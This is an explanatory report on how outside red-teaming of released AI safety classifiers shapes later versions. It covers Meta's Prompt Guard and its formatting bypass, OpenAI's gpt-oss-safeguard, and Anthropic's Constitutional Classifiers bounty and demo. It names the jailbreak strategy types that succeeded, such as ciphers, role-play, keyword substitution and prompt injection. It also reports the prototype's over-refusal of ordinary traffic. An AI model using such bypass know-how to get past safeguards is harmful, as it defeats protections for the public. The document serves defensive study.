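# Public red-teaming of released safety classifiers, and how outside feedback shapes later versions

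## What a safety classifier does and how outsiders get to test it

A safety classifier is a model that reads the text going into or coming out of an AI system and labels it as allowed or harmful, so that the system can block the harmful text. It is one kind of guardrail, the general name for any filter that limits what an AI model accepts or says. The companies behind large language models (the text-generating models that power chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT) also train the models themselves to refuse dangerous requests. People keep finding ways around that training, so the classifier provides a second layer of protection when the training fails.

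Classifiers also fail, so developers let outsiders attack them to find out how. They publish the classifier for download, open a public challenge or pay for reports, then use the results to change the next version. Deliberately attacking a system, with permission, to find its failures is called red-teaming. A jailbreak is an input that gets harmful content out of a system despite its safeguards. Developers worry most about the universal jailbreak, a single attack strategy that works across most or all of the harmful questions in a domain such as biological weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, explains why. Someone without training who wants to carry out a long scientific process needs detailed answers at nearly every step and can't check them, so a method that works every time helps them far more than one answer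 that slips through.

### From text to decision

A classifier may take in a user's request, the model's answer, or both. Most classifiers learn from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people collect thousands of samples and label each one safe or unsafe under a written policy. The classifier never receives the policy and infers the boundary from what the unsafe samples have in common, so changing the policy means retraining the classifier. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers also learn from examples, but a language model writes most of them from a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard instead takes in the policy with the text each time and returns a conclusion with its reasoning. This makes the policy easy to change, but the method is slow, and OpenAI concedes that a classifier trained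 on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still do better.

A safety classifier usually computes a numerical score for a text before giving a verdict. Llama Guard, a family of classifiers from Meta, gives "safe" or "unsafe" as the first word of its output, and *TWGuard* (2026), a case study in adapting a guardrail to a local language setting, uses the probability of that first word as the score. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) lets the operator pick a threshold between 0 and 1, and the system treats a text as unsafe once the probability of "unsafe" reaches that level. Anthropic's 2025 output classifier computes a new score after every token (a word or part of a word) to estimate whether the complete answer will be harmful, and the answer stops if a score passes the threshold.

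Outsiders often cannot see a classifier's confidence score. *Poly-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of guardrails, had to leave out every measure that depends on these scores because commercial services such as Azure Content Safety and Bedrock Guardrail return only a decision.

### Two kinds of error and the threshold between them

A false negative, or missed detection, is harmful content that the classifier lets through, and a false positive is harmless content that it blocks. The false-negative rate is a share of all harmful texts, while the false-positive rate is a share of all harmless ones. *TRACE* (2026), another guardrail benchmark, links a high false-negative rate to users being exposed to unsafe material and a high false-positive rate to a product that is worse to use.

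Lowering the threshold lets the classifier block text on weaker evidence, so it catches more harmful texts but also blocks more harmless ones. Raising it does the reverse. Many released classifiers come with a threshold of 0.5, an arbitrary value. When *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) tested classifiers on Southeast Asian languages, two fine-tuned ones, ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B, had the best balance between catching harm and avoiding false alarms at a threshold of around 0.1.

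Classifiers vary considerably in how much harmful text they catch when they are allowed very few false positives. *Granite Guardian* (2024) includes a table of detection rates for classifiers of its time. On the usual reading of its column headings, Llama Guard 3 8B caught 65% of harmful texts at a false-positive rate of 10%, 32% at 1%, and 3% at 0.1%. Those models are now old, but the problem persists. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) reports that a small classifier trained only on labels kept far more of its detection rate at a strict false-positive rate than a guard that reasons step by step before its verdict.

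To set the thresholds for Anthropic's input and output classifiers, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that stopped the most attacks within fixed limits on false positives. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, the guarded system could wrongly refuse at most half a percentage point more than the unguarded one. For single questions the limit was 5%. An earlier prototype, built for robustness above all, refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, while the later system added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate. Moving the thresholds was only part of that change, since Sharma and colleagues also wrote a much fuller description of harmless content and trained new classifiers. Changing a classifier's threshold only trades missed attacks against false positives, and improving that tradeoff takes retraining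 or a new design.

### A million chats

Suppose a service handles a million chats, 100 of which are harmful. The classifier catches 95 of the harmful chats and has a false-positive rate of only 0.1%, so it also blocks about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Of the about 1,095 chats it blocks, roughly 91% are harmless.

The next table moves the threshold of this imaginary classifier up and down.

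| Threshold | Harmful chats caught (of 100) | False-positive rate | Harmless chats blocked | Harmless share of all blocked chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 1% | about 10,000 | 99% |
| Middle | 95 | 0.1% | about 1,000 | 91% |
| High | 80 | 0.01% | about 100 | 56% |

Even at the high setting, which misses a fifth of the harmful chats, more than half of the people blocked have done nothing wrong. This happens because harmful chats are rare. If h is the share of chats that are harmful, r the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the false-positive rate, the harmful share of blocked chats is hr / (hr + (1 − h)f). When h is very small, most blocks are correct only if f is even smaller.

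The same arithmetic helps interpret published figures. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a month-long test of a newer Anthropic system on live traffic, without letting it block anything. The system would have refused 0.05% of queries, or 500 in a million. That figure includes both correct and mistaken refusals. If dangerous requests are as rare as one would hope, most of the 500 were harmless, but the rate alone doesn't show how many were.

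The example treats the harmful chats as a fixed set, but an attacker who meets a refusal can reword the request and try again. If a classifier catches 95% of attempts, an attacker who makes twenty independent attempts has a 64% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, and one success falls far short of a universal jailbreak. Still, a catch rate measured on a fixed list of attacks is a poor guide to how well the classifier will stop someone who keeps trying.

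### Why a developer's own tests leave gaps

A developer can test only the attacks it knows or can derive from known ones. To account for this, Sharma and colleagues built their automated test from published techniques, their own internal red-teaming and various text transformations, and set aside 5,681 attempts that used methods absent from the training augmentation. The guarded system refused over 95% of these held-out attempts. But they all still came from a toolkit Anthropic had assembled, so the result is good evidence about variations on known attacks and weaker evidence about new attacks that outsiders might devise.

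Outside testers also add hours of testing. Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty program for the prototype, including university professors, professional red-teamers and newcomers, and 183 actively participated. Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent about 4,700 hours over two months (90% interval roughly 3,200 to 7,400), which is more than two years of full-time work for one person. They warn that the estimate relies on participants' reports of their own time and may be too high.

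Some of the flaws outsiders find are outside the classifier. One report in that bounty looked at first like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was an error in the surrounding software, which let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the classifier had flagged the answer. The classifier would have passed a test that left out that software.

A team that tunes its threshold on English conversations also has no particular reason to expect the same balance between missed harms and false alarms in Thai or Tagalog. *SEA-SafeguardBench* suggests that the default threshold can be far from the best one. Everyday speakers of a language also know its slang and euphemisms, and which harmless phrases sound alarming.

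Outside testers have blind spots too. Cunningham and colleagues describe one version of their system for which no bounty participant found a jailbreak that answered all the target questions in full detail. Expert red-teamers working outside the bounty then found universal jailbreaks for it, with substantial effort and automated tools. A failure to find a jailbreak always depends on who tested the system and what time and tools they had.

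### Four forms of access

Outsiders' findings depend heavily on their level of access. Researchers commonly classify access by how much of a model the tester can see. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the tester sends inputs and reads outputs, from grey-box access, which adds some internals such as probabilities, and white-box access, which opens the whole model. For safety classifiers, the number of tries a tester gets and what the developer can record are also relevant.

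| Form of access | What the tester sees | Number of tries | What the developer can log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Parameters and scores, at any threshold | No limit | Nothing, unless someone writes in |
| Public demo | An answer or a block, sometimes a grader's verdict | As many as fit into the opening period | Every chat |
| Live product with a bounty | An answer or a block | Open-ended while the bounty runs | Every chat |
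| Invited testing | Usually an answer or a block, sometimes internals | Depends on the agreement | Every query on the developer's systems, with a known person behind it |

An open-weight classifier is one whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, anyone can download, run and inspect. Meta's Prompt Guard is a small example. OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in October 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and modify it, and cited feedback from researchers as a reason for the release. Testers can read the scores, change the threshold and run a million texts overnight on their own computers, without the developer recording any of it. The developer also can't recall copies already downloaded, so a fix reaches only those who install the next version. Even a tester who knows the classifier perfectly may know little about a product built on it, because each operator chooses its own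 policy and decides what to do with the classifier's verdict.

In a **public demo**, anyone may attack a classifier on the developer's servers for a limited time. Anthropic ran one for a week in February 2025 and counted 339 participants and more than 300,000 chats (*Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough to count, which is more help than a real attacker gets, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout. Outside companies also run contests. The AI security firm Gray Swan relaunched its own in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading developers (Kahn, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, 2026).

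Outsiders can test classifiers in a live product through a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay for reports of flaws that meet set conditions. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's most advanced model with the classifiers then in use, and may report at any time. One stated aim is to test whether Anthropic's monitoring detects the attacks, which can't be tested with a classifier running on a tester's own computer. The developer of a live system can also investigate accounts that repeatedly trigger the classifier and, if those users have found a hole, update the classifier while the attacks are still going on.

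Not all AI bug bounties pay for jailbreaks. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) listed Anthropic's payments for universal jailbreaks, no programme at DeepSeek, and a Google programme that excluded jailbreaks. When OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it excluded jailbreaks and pointed researchers to private campaigns.

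**Invited testing.** In the last form, which includes those private campaigns, the developer picks the testers. This overlaps with live bounties, since Anthropic's standing programme also requires an application. OpenAI (2026) turned its biology bounty into an ongoing private programme in July and doubled the top reward to $50,000. Invited testers can receive more information than the public does. In Anthropic's prototype bounty, they got a description of the system's architecture, and after a first submission they learned which answers had counted and could try once more. Deeper access is possible under contract but remains rare. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access is often limited to black-box queries and depends on the developer's discretion. Testers may also have little time. Charnock and colleagues mention two organisations that had less than a week with Claude Sonnet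 4.5.

### What publication gives away

Releasing a classifier's weights helps both defenders and attackers. A researcher can measure its errors in a language the developer never tested, and a small company can use it instead of building its own. An attacker can privately test inputs until one gets past the classifier, then use that input against any product that runs the same classifier.

Charnock and colleagues see a milder version of this risk even with vetted evaluators, whose knowledge of a classifier's weaknesses could help adversaries if it leaked. They think confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and controlled interfaces can probably contain that risk. These measures don't apply to a classifier released as a file that anyone may copy.

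Developers who keep their classifiers closed still have to decide how much to disclose about them. Sharma and colleagues published their method but left out some details for security. Cunningham and colleagues described two families of attack on an older generation of classifiers in the same paper that presented a replacement. The bounty programs are stricter about disclosure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) puts all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement, and Anthropic forbids participants to reveal a jailbreak without its consent, even after it has fixed the problem. These rules keep working attacks away from people who would reuse them, but they also keep the findings from other developers whose classifiers may have the same weakness.

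## Classifiers released as downloadable weights

Anyone who downloads a classifier can attack it and publish the result without asking the developer. Meta released Prompt Guard alongside its Llama 3.1 language models in July 2024, and within a week outsiders had published a way to bypass it. Meta released a second version nine months later. It has described both versions in some detail, which makes it possible to examine each change for the influence of outside reports.

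### The first Prompt Guard

Prompt Guard detects attacks on a language model rather than harmful subjects. Meta's *Prompt Guard 86M*, the first version's model card (the documentation released with the weights), describes two kinds of attack. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in outside material, such as a web page that an AI assistant reads, that makes the model do something its user didn't ask for. Meta defines a jailbreak here as an explicit attempt to override the model's instructions or safety training. The classifier gave each text one of three labels: "benign", "injection" or "jailbreak". Meta suggested checking users' own messages only for jailbreaks and checking outside material for both, since there is little reason for a web page to contain instructions for an AI.

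The classifier is small by current standards, with 86 million parameters plus 192 million for its vocabulary, and a developer can run it without special hardware before every call to a language model. On test data from the same sources as its training data, it caught 99.9% of jailbreaks with 0.4% false positives. On an unfamiliar set of English jailbreaks, it caught 97.5% with 3.9% false positives. Meta warned that people could use the open weights to design attacks against the classifier.

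In *Bypassing Meta's LLaMA Classifier* (2024), the AI security company Robust Intelligence reported that a simple change in text formatting made Prompt Guard pass 449 of 450 harmful prompts that it had previously flagged.

The perfect score before the change is weak evidence of accuracy, because the test included no harmless texts and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored the same. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a public collection of requests that a chatbot ought to refuse. According to SC Media's *Meta’s PromptGuard model bypassed by simple jailbreak, researchers say*, 433 of the prompts were injections and 17 were jailbreaks. These are probably the labels Prompt Guard gave them, in which case it was misclassifying ordinary harmful requests as injections. The main result still holds, because only the formatting of the prompts changed.

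Robust Intelligence told Meta about the problem, suggested countermeasures and opened a public issue on GitHub, where Meta keeps the code for its Llama models. Its post of 29 July 2024 describes Meta as "actively working on a fix". Robust Intelligence later became part of Cisco, and the edition on Cisco's site, *Bypassing Meta’s LLaMA Classifier*, says instead that Meta has fixed the problem. Cisco doesn't describe the fix or say which version contains it.

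The security company Mindgard told Meta on 11 March 2025 about further ways to evade the classifier, and published its notice two days later (*Meta Prompt Guard Guardrail Evasion*, 2025). Prompt Guard 2 followed within seven weeks.

### What changed in Prompt Guard 2

Meta presented the new version on 29 April 2025 as part of LlamaFirewall, a free set of guardrails for AI agents (language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser). *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) and Meta's new model card, *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, describe the changes.

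**Tokenization.** A classifier splits text into tokens before processing it, and some attacks disrupt this step so that the classifier no longer recognises a phrase from its training. Prompt Guard 2 has a modified tokenizer, the component that does the splitting, to resist such attacks. Of all the changes, this one most closely matches the problem Robust Intelligence reported. But Meta published no result for the tokenizer alone and no rerun of the 450 prompts.

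**Training loss.** The loss is the number that training tries to make small, and it determines which mistakes cost the classifier most. Prompt Guard 2 keeps the standard loss, called cross-entropy, and adds a penalty inspired by work that Liu and colleagues published in 2020 on recognising unfamiliar inputs. Suppose the classifier gives a text two raw scores, b for benign and m for malicious. In its simplest form, the text's "energy" is

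E = −log(eᵇ + eᵐ),

which becomes strongly negative when either score is very large. Cross-entropy always rewards a higher b on the harmless training examples, even when the classifier already labels them correctly. The new penalty applies to harmless examples with strongly negative energy, so training no longer gains much from pushing b to extremes. Meta's explanation is that the classifier then fits itself less tightly to the harmless texts it happened to train on, and raises fewer false alarms on harmless texts of other kinds.

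Meta compared the versions on a private benchmark built from datasets it had not used in training:

| Version | AUC, English | Attacks caught at 1% false positives, English | AUC, multilingual | Time per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | .987 | 21.2% | .983 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | .998 | 97.5% | .995 | 92.4 ms |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | .995 | 88.7% | .942 | 19.3 ms |

These are the model card's figures. The *LlamaFirewall* paper has .98 instead of .998 for the larger new model, probably a misprint.

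AUC, the area under the curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. It hardly changed between versions, while the share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose more than fourfold. This can happen because AUC averages over all thresholds. The old classifier ranked most attacks above most harmless texts, but the top-scoring 1% of harmless texts outscored nearly four-fifths of the attacks. An operator who could tolerate only a few false alarms had to set the threshold above those harmless texts, and so missed most attacks.

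Meta attributes this jump to the new loss. That may well be right, but the training data changed at the same time, and Meta reports no experiment that changes the loss alone. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison because the benchmark is private. Both model cards happen to contain the figure 97.5%, but the first version reached it on a different test set and with nearly four times the false-positive rate.

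Chennabasappa and colleagues list a larger training mix of harmless web text, user prompts, known attacks, newly generated synthetic attacks, and data from red-teaming earlier versions of Prompt Guard. Meta doesn't identify the red-teamers, and the first version's model card described red-teaming data in almost the same words before any outsider could have tested the weights, so this description doesn't show that Meta used outside reports.

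**The "injection" label.** Prompt Guard 2 labels a text as either benign or malicious. A text counts as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. Meta found the old "injection" category "too broad to be useful". Chennabasappa and colleagues explain that the classifier produced too many false positives because it could not detect whether an instruction was out of place without information about what the user wanted.

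This makes the two versions harder to compare. A narrower definition leaves fewer borderline cases to get wrong, so some of the improvement may come from the new definition. Repeating Robust Intelligence's test would not show whether the new tokenizer works, either. Prompt Guard 2 could let many of those harmful requests through because they contain no attempt to override anything, which would be correct under the new definition.

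**Model sizes.** Meta added a smaller model with 22 million parameters for people who need speed or have little computing power. It takes about a fifth of the time per text but does worse outside English, as the table shows. Meta had no multilingual base model of that size to start from.

Chennabasappa and colleagues used AgentDojo for a test closer to real use. In this public benchmark, agents work on everyday tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material the agents read. The researchers replayed recorded runs from ten language models. Without a guardrail, attacks succeeded 17.6% of the time. The larger Prompt Guard 2 reduced this to 7.5%, while the share of tasks the agents completed fell only from 47.7% to 47.0%.

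LlamaFirewall also includes AlignmentCheck, which uses a large language model to compare an agent's actions with its user's goal. It is meant to detect some of the attacks previously covered by the old "injection" label. With both guardrails, the attack success rate was 1.75%, but task completion dropped to 42.7%.

The model card also gives AgentDojo results for both versions. With thresholds set so that each classifier reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%, Prompt Guard 1 prevented 67.6% of attacks and the larger Prompt Guard 2 prevented 81.2%. That is a solid improvement, but a much smaller one than on the private benchmark.

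The runs were recordings, so no attacker could react to the classifier. Chennabasappa and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark focuses on a narrow class of attacks. According to Claremont Graduate University's *When the Firewall Fails* (2025), researchers at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol had bypassed LlamaFirewall as well by July 2025.

### Which changes came from outside

Meta links none of these changes to a particular outside report.

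| Change | Reason Meta gives | Connection with outside reports |
|---|---|---|
| Modified tokenizer | Attacks on the way text is split | Inferred from a close match in subject and timing |
| New training loss | False positives on unfamiliar text | No visible sign |
| Larger training set | Accuracy and resistance to new attacks | Possible, since some data came from unnamed red-teamers |
| No "injection" label | Category too broad, too many false positives | No visible sign |
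| Smaller model | Speed and cost | No visible sign |

The acknowledgements in *LlamaFirewall* credit Adam Bali with experiments that influenced Prompt Guard 2, but they don't mention Robust Intelligence or Mindgard. In the new model card, Meta invites people to report vulnerabilities and promises to "look to incorporate improvements into future versions", but that promise does not credit earlier reports.

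The tokenizer is still a fairly strong example of outside feedback shaping a later version. Meta had acknowledged a formatting flaw, and its next version came with a defence against formatting attacks. But Meta's own staff could have found the same weakness, and other people may have reported it. Nine months also passed between the report and the new version, a long wait for a fix that users can install.

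A much smaller contribution is easier to trace. On 23 July 2024, a Hugging Face employee with the username Xenova proposed a correction to the example code on Prompt Guard's page at Hugging Face, the site that hosts the weights. The proposal, *Fix example code indentation*, and the accepted change have the same date, and anyone can see who made the change. No similar record connects the GitHub issue with the new tokenizer.

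*Llama Guard 3 8B*, Meta's notes on the third version of its safety classifier, describes extra training data for new harm categories, more languages and tool use. Meta also added harmless prompts that language models tend to refuse, to reduce false positives. Users may have complained about false positives, but Meta doesn't give that as the reason for adding the prompts.

The fourth version follows Meta's product line even more closely. According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Meta designed it to work with the Llama 4 models and made it by cutting down one of them so that it could handle images as well as text. On Meta's in-house test of model answers in English, it caught 69% of harmful ones, 4 percentage points more than its predecessor, and its false-positive rate fell by 3 points to 11%. In other languages, Meta reports that it caught 43%, 2 points fewer than before.

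### What the weights let outsiders do

Robust Intelligence found the formatting flaw by comparing Meta's weights with those of the public Microsoft model that Meta had started from. Someone who could only query the classifier on a server could not have made that comparison, though they might have found the flaw by trial and error. Researchers who have the weights can also run unlimited tests locally and publish an error rate, whereas a bounty participant might have only a handful of failures to show.

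Users can also fix the classifier themselves. Meta recommends training it further on texts from the user's own application and provides a tutorial. A company that learns of a flaw doesn't have to wait for Meta's next release if it has examples of the attack and someone who knows how to train a model, but many small companies have neither.

Public discussion lets users learn from one another. The copies of the Hugging Face pages used for these counts show 22 discussion threads for Meta's Llama Guard 2, 30 for Llama Guard 3 and 25 for Llama Guard 4. Such threads can concern anything from a login problem to a serious flaw, so the counts are only a rough sign of outside interest. Reporting a flaw publicly warns everyone who uses the classifier, including people the developer cannot contact. It alerts attackers just as quickly, so many testers wait before they publish.

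Reports may also end up in databases. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a public monitor of AI incidents. Its entry *Meta's AI Safety Model Vulnerability Exposed* (2024) classes the Prompt Guard flaw as a hazard, meaning it could plausibly lead to harm but nobody has reported any. Such an entry helps people find the flaw long after news coverage has faded. It is less useful to an engineer, because it lists affected industries and types of harm but no corrected version to install. The text is partly machine-written, and the labels are inconsistent, with four press articles about the flaw listed as hazards and a fifth as an actual incident.

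### Old versions stay in use

Meta can't recall the copies people have downloaded, so it can only ask them to switch. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a page of developer documentation, states that "developers should migrate" and calls the new version a drop-in replacement for all use cases. Some programs need changes, though, because Meta's example code for the first version takes the jailbreak score from the third of three positions, and the new classifier has only two labels. Anyone who relied on the "injection" label to screen web pages also needs another way to do so.

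Many people have evidently not switched to the second version. On 3 June 2026, when it had been available for over a year, Hugging Face showed 897,744 downloads of the first version in the previous month and 147,935 of the second version's larger model. The latest count for the first version, from 9 September 2026, is 4,494,080. The data record doesn't specify a period, but Hugging Face labels the same counter "Downloads last month" on the model's page, so the count very probably covers about a month, not the two years since release.

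The number of users can't be inferred from the 4.5 million downloads, because automated systems often fetch a model again each time they start. One large company with such a setup could account for much of the total, including the fivefold rise over the summer. Some downloads will also come from researchers studying the old flaw. A count of small public apps on Hugging Face points the other way, with 37 using the larger Prompt Guard 2 in June and 26 using the first version. The download counts still show that the old weights were being downloaded heavily more than two years after Robust Intelligence published its report, and well after Meta had published a successor.

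Copies hosted elsewhere make the problem worse. In June 2026, Microsoft's Azure catalogue of AI models still offered the first version as *Prompt-Guard-86M* (2024). The catalogue page reads "Version: 2", which is Microsoft's own numbering for the entry, but a hurried developer could easily mistake the model for Prompt Guard 2.

Meta requires people to give their name, date of birth and organisation before they download the weights from its own Hugging Face pages, so in principle it knows who some of its users are. But an unaffiliated account has re-uploaded Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* under the name "project-free-llama", and Meta cannot count on reaching people who get the weights from such a copy.

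### A classifier that takes its policy as text

Because OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reads its policy alongside each text, users can act on some kinds of feedback without changing the weights. For example, a gaming forum might ban posts that sell cheating software, and sellers might start using a new slang word for it. The operator can read the model's reasoning on a post it missed, see that the policy doesn't cover the word, add a sentence that does, and run the model on the post again.

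OpenAI uses the same approach in its own products, through an internal tool called Safety Reasoner. When it launches a new model, it often begins with a strict policy, then adjusts the wording as it learns which risks occur in practice. Safety reasoning takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of the total in some recent launches. To save time, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to pick out the texts that might matter and sends only those to the slower model.

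Editing the policy helps only when the policy caused the error. If a model misses a harmful text because of odd formatting, or because it handles the language badly, a clearer definition of harm may do nothing, and someone has to change the model or the software around it. Frequent retraining by volunteers is also less realistic for the larger gpt-oss-safeguard, which has 117 billion parameters, more than a thousand times as many as Prompt Guard's core.

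OpenAI developed gpt-oss-safeguard with ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools), an organisation that builds free safety software. The companies SafetyKit, Tomoro and Discord also took part in early testing. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) credits "feedback from the open-source community" but doesn't connect any feature to a particular suggestion.

ROOST set up a forum for later feedback at the same time. In the ROOST Model Community, people who moderate online platforms and researchers who study moderation share policies, test results and complaints through a public GitHub repository. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* says that the technology "can never be withdrawn or rolled back". ROOST means this as a guarantee to users that OpenAI will not take the model away, but it also means that any flaw in the released weights cannot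 be withdrawn.

The community held its first hackathon in San Francisco on 8 December 2025. Chang, Jernite and Shen report in *Open Collaboration in Action* that there were 75 participants, who could develop policies, test models or build applications. One team, with humanitarian aid in mind, tested how well the model worked when the policy or the prompt was not in English. Another left out the policy and tested whether the model would call controversial statements "good", to find out what preferences it had of its own. Some participants also tried to jailbreak it. The first two projects concern the model more than anyone's policy, so OpenAI would probably need a new version to fix any serious problems they found.

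The next large release was a set of policies that OpenAI published in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). They cover six areas of risk to teenagers, including graphic violence, harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges, and are written as prompts that developers can give directly to gpt-oss-safeguard. Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, and the organisation everyone.ai advised on what the policies should cover and how to handle difficult cases. Anyone can propose changes through the ROOST repository, translate the policies or add new areas. everyone.ai has already written its own policy on chatbots that encourage teenagers to depend on them.

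Here OpenAI does name the outsiders who shaped a release and describes their contributions. They were invited experts rather than testers who had broken the classifier. The announcement includes no figures on how much the new policies improve the model's detection of harm.

The model has not visibly changed. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b*, the model card for the larger version, commits the company to "incorporating user feedback" and to working with the community on future releases. On 24 August 2026, ten months after the launch, the card still named no successor, so users had no later version to check for the effects of their reports.

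## Public challenges against a classifier that does not change

Anyone can download Prompt Guard or gpt-oss-safeguard and attack it in private. Anthropic runs its Constitutional Classifiers on its own servers, so outsiders can attack them only when Anthropic allows it. It opened the first generation twice, in a two-month bounty for invited testers and then in a week-long public demo in February 2025. The two used different questions and rules, and only the demo produced a universal jailbreak.

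### How Anthropic built the first classifiers

Sharma and colleagues began with their list of rules, which they call a constitution. In Anthropic's example, the rules allow recipes for mustard and forbid recipes for mustard gas. A "helpful-only" model, which is not trained to refuse harmful requests, then wrote questions covering the categories in the rules, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removed any refusals. Anthropic made more examples by translating the existing ones, rewording them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks.

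For the prototype, Anthropic also had a model invent attacks from descriptions of known ones, and trained the classifiers on the invented attacks that worked. It dropped this step for its later chemical-weapons classifiers because the harmless examples that went with the attacks were too close to the forbidden categories and made the training data noisy.

Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers with and without examples from the rules about harmless content, and including those examples improved robustness by over 40%. This is probably because a classifier that can't tell school chemistry from weapons chemistry gives high scores to both, so keeping false positives low requires a higher threshold, which misses more attacks.

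Anthropic used this data to train two language models as classifiers. The input classifier reads what the user sends and gives one verdict. The output classifier scores only the answer, token by token. Because it never reads the question, a user could try to get past it by asking for the answer in a code that means nothing on its own. Anthropic therefore trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up such a code.

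For an answer of T tokens, the output classifier's training minimises

L = λN + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1, …, T.

Here y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and pₜ is the classifier's estimate after t tokens. BCE, or binary cross-entropy, is a penalty that grows as the estimate moves away from the correct label. N is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, weighted by λ. This loss keeps the classifier from becoming too different from the language model it started as.

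Early in training, pₜ is simply the score sₜ at that token. Sharma and colleagues then gradually replace it with the highest score so far:

pₜ = (1 − ω)sₜ + ω max(s₁, …, sₜ),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three-quarters of training. The maximum matches how the classifier works in practice, because one score above the threshold ends the answer for good. A single high score in the middle of a harmless answer therefore raises the penalty at every later token, which teaches the classifier to avoid brief false alarms.

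A classifier that stops an answer partway through can do so after the user has already seen harmful text. Sharma and colleagues checked for this in 10,000 answers to automated attacks. They took each answer that the output classifier had blocked and cut it at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17% of all attempts, the text before the cut was harmful.

### The invited bounty

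Anthropic ran the bounty with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. It chose most of the 405 invitees from about 800 applicants, whom a Claude model scored for effort, skill and ethics. The 183 active participants each sent at least 15 queries and were blocked at least three times.

The prototype classifiers guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was one of Anthropic's current models at the time. Participants were given ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and could earn up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions they got the model to answer. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. A jailbreak was universal if a single strategy got answers to all ten questions.

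No participant met the challenge's goal. Sharma and colleagues received 113 reports and excluded 28, mostly because they were invalid or concerned the wrong subject. Nine of the remaining 85 reports contained answers to more than six questions. When they counted only answers as detailed as an unguarded model's, no report contained more than five. By that standard, the most successful participant got only six answers across all their reports.

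The questions varied widely in difficulty. More than 30 reports contained an answer to the easiest question, and only four had one for the hardest. A jailbreak counts as universal only if it gets answers to all ten questions, so the result depends heavily on which questions Anthropic chose. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered.

Anthropic reported over 3,000 hours of effort in its announcement, near the low end of the range around the paper's estimate of 4,700. Sharma and colleagues made that estimate by dividing the usage logs into equal time slots and counting those in which a participant sent at least one query. They chose the slot length so that the totals matched the hours 69 participants reported in a survey.

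Sharma and colleagues later replayed a random tenth of the participants' queries against several versions of the system. Only about 16% got a sufficiently detailed answer from the helpful-only model, which has no safeguards. The rate was about 14% for the model with ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added and 0.5% with both classifiers. Sharma and colleagues think even the helpful-only rate was low because participants had changed the meaning of their questions to get them past the safeguards.

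The bounty is good evidence that a classifier can hold out against many determined people. But the prototype refused ordinary requests too often to be used in a product. The demo tested a later set of classifiers.

### The public demo

The demo ran from 3 to 10 February 2025. It had eight levels, each with one question about chemical weapons. Anthropic offered no money at first, but on 5 February it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

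No one passed all eight levels in the first five days. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Jan Leike announced on 9 February that one person had passed all eight, but without a universal jailbreak. By the end, four participants had finished. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who competed as a team, won the $20,000 for a universal jailbreak. Valen Tagliabue won the $10,000 for finishing first. Anthropic paid the other two finishers, Hunter Senft-Grupp and Andres Aldana, $25,000 between them, bringing the total to $55,000.

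Anthropic had to decide which of the four strategies were universal. It judged Senft-Grupp's borderline because he had to supply parts of the last answer himself and substantially change the prompt for some other questions. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* says the remaining two finishers used several separate jailbreaks. Distinguishing one adaptable strategy from several related ones takes judgement, and with only four finishers, one borderline case matters to the count of universal strategies.

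Anthropic says the most successful types of strategy were ciphers and encodings, role-play scenarios, keyword substitution and prompt injection. Participants in the earlier bounty had already used encodings, role-play and prompt injection, so the demo mainly showed that familiar kinds of attack could still succeed when skilled people adapted them to these classifiers.

| | Invited bounty | Public demo |
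|---|---|---|
| Open to | 405 invited people | Anyone |
| Duration | Two months | One week |
| Questions | 10, on four kinds of weapon | 8, on chemical weapons |
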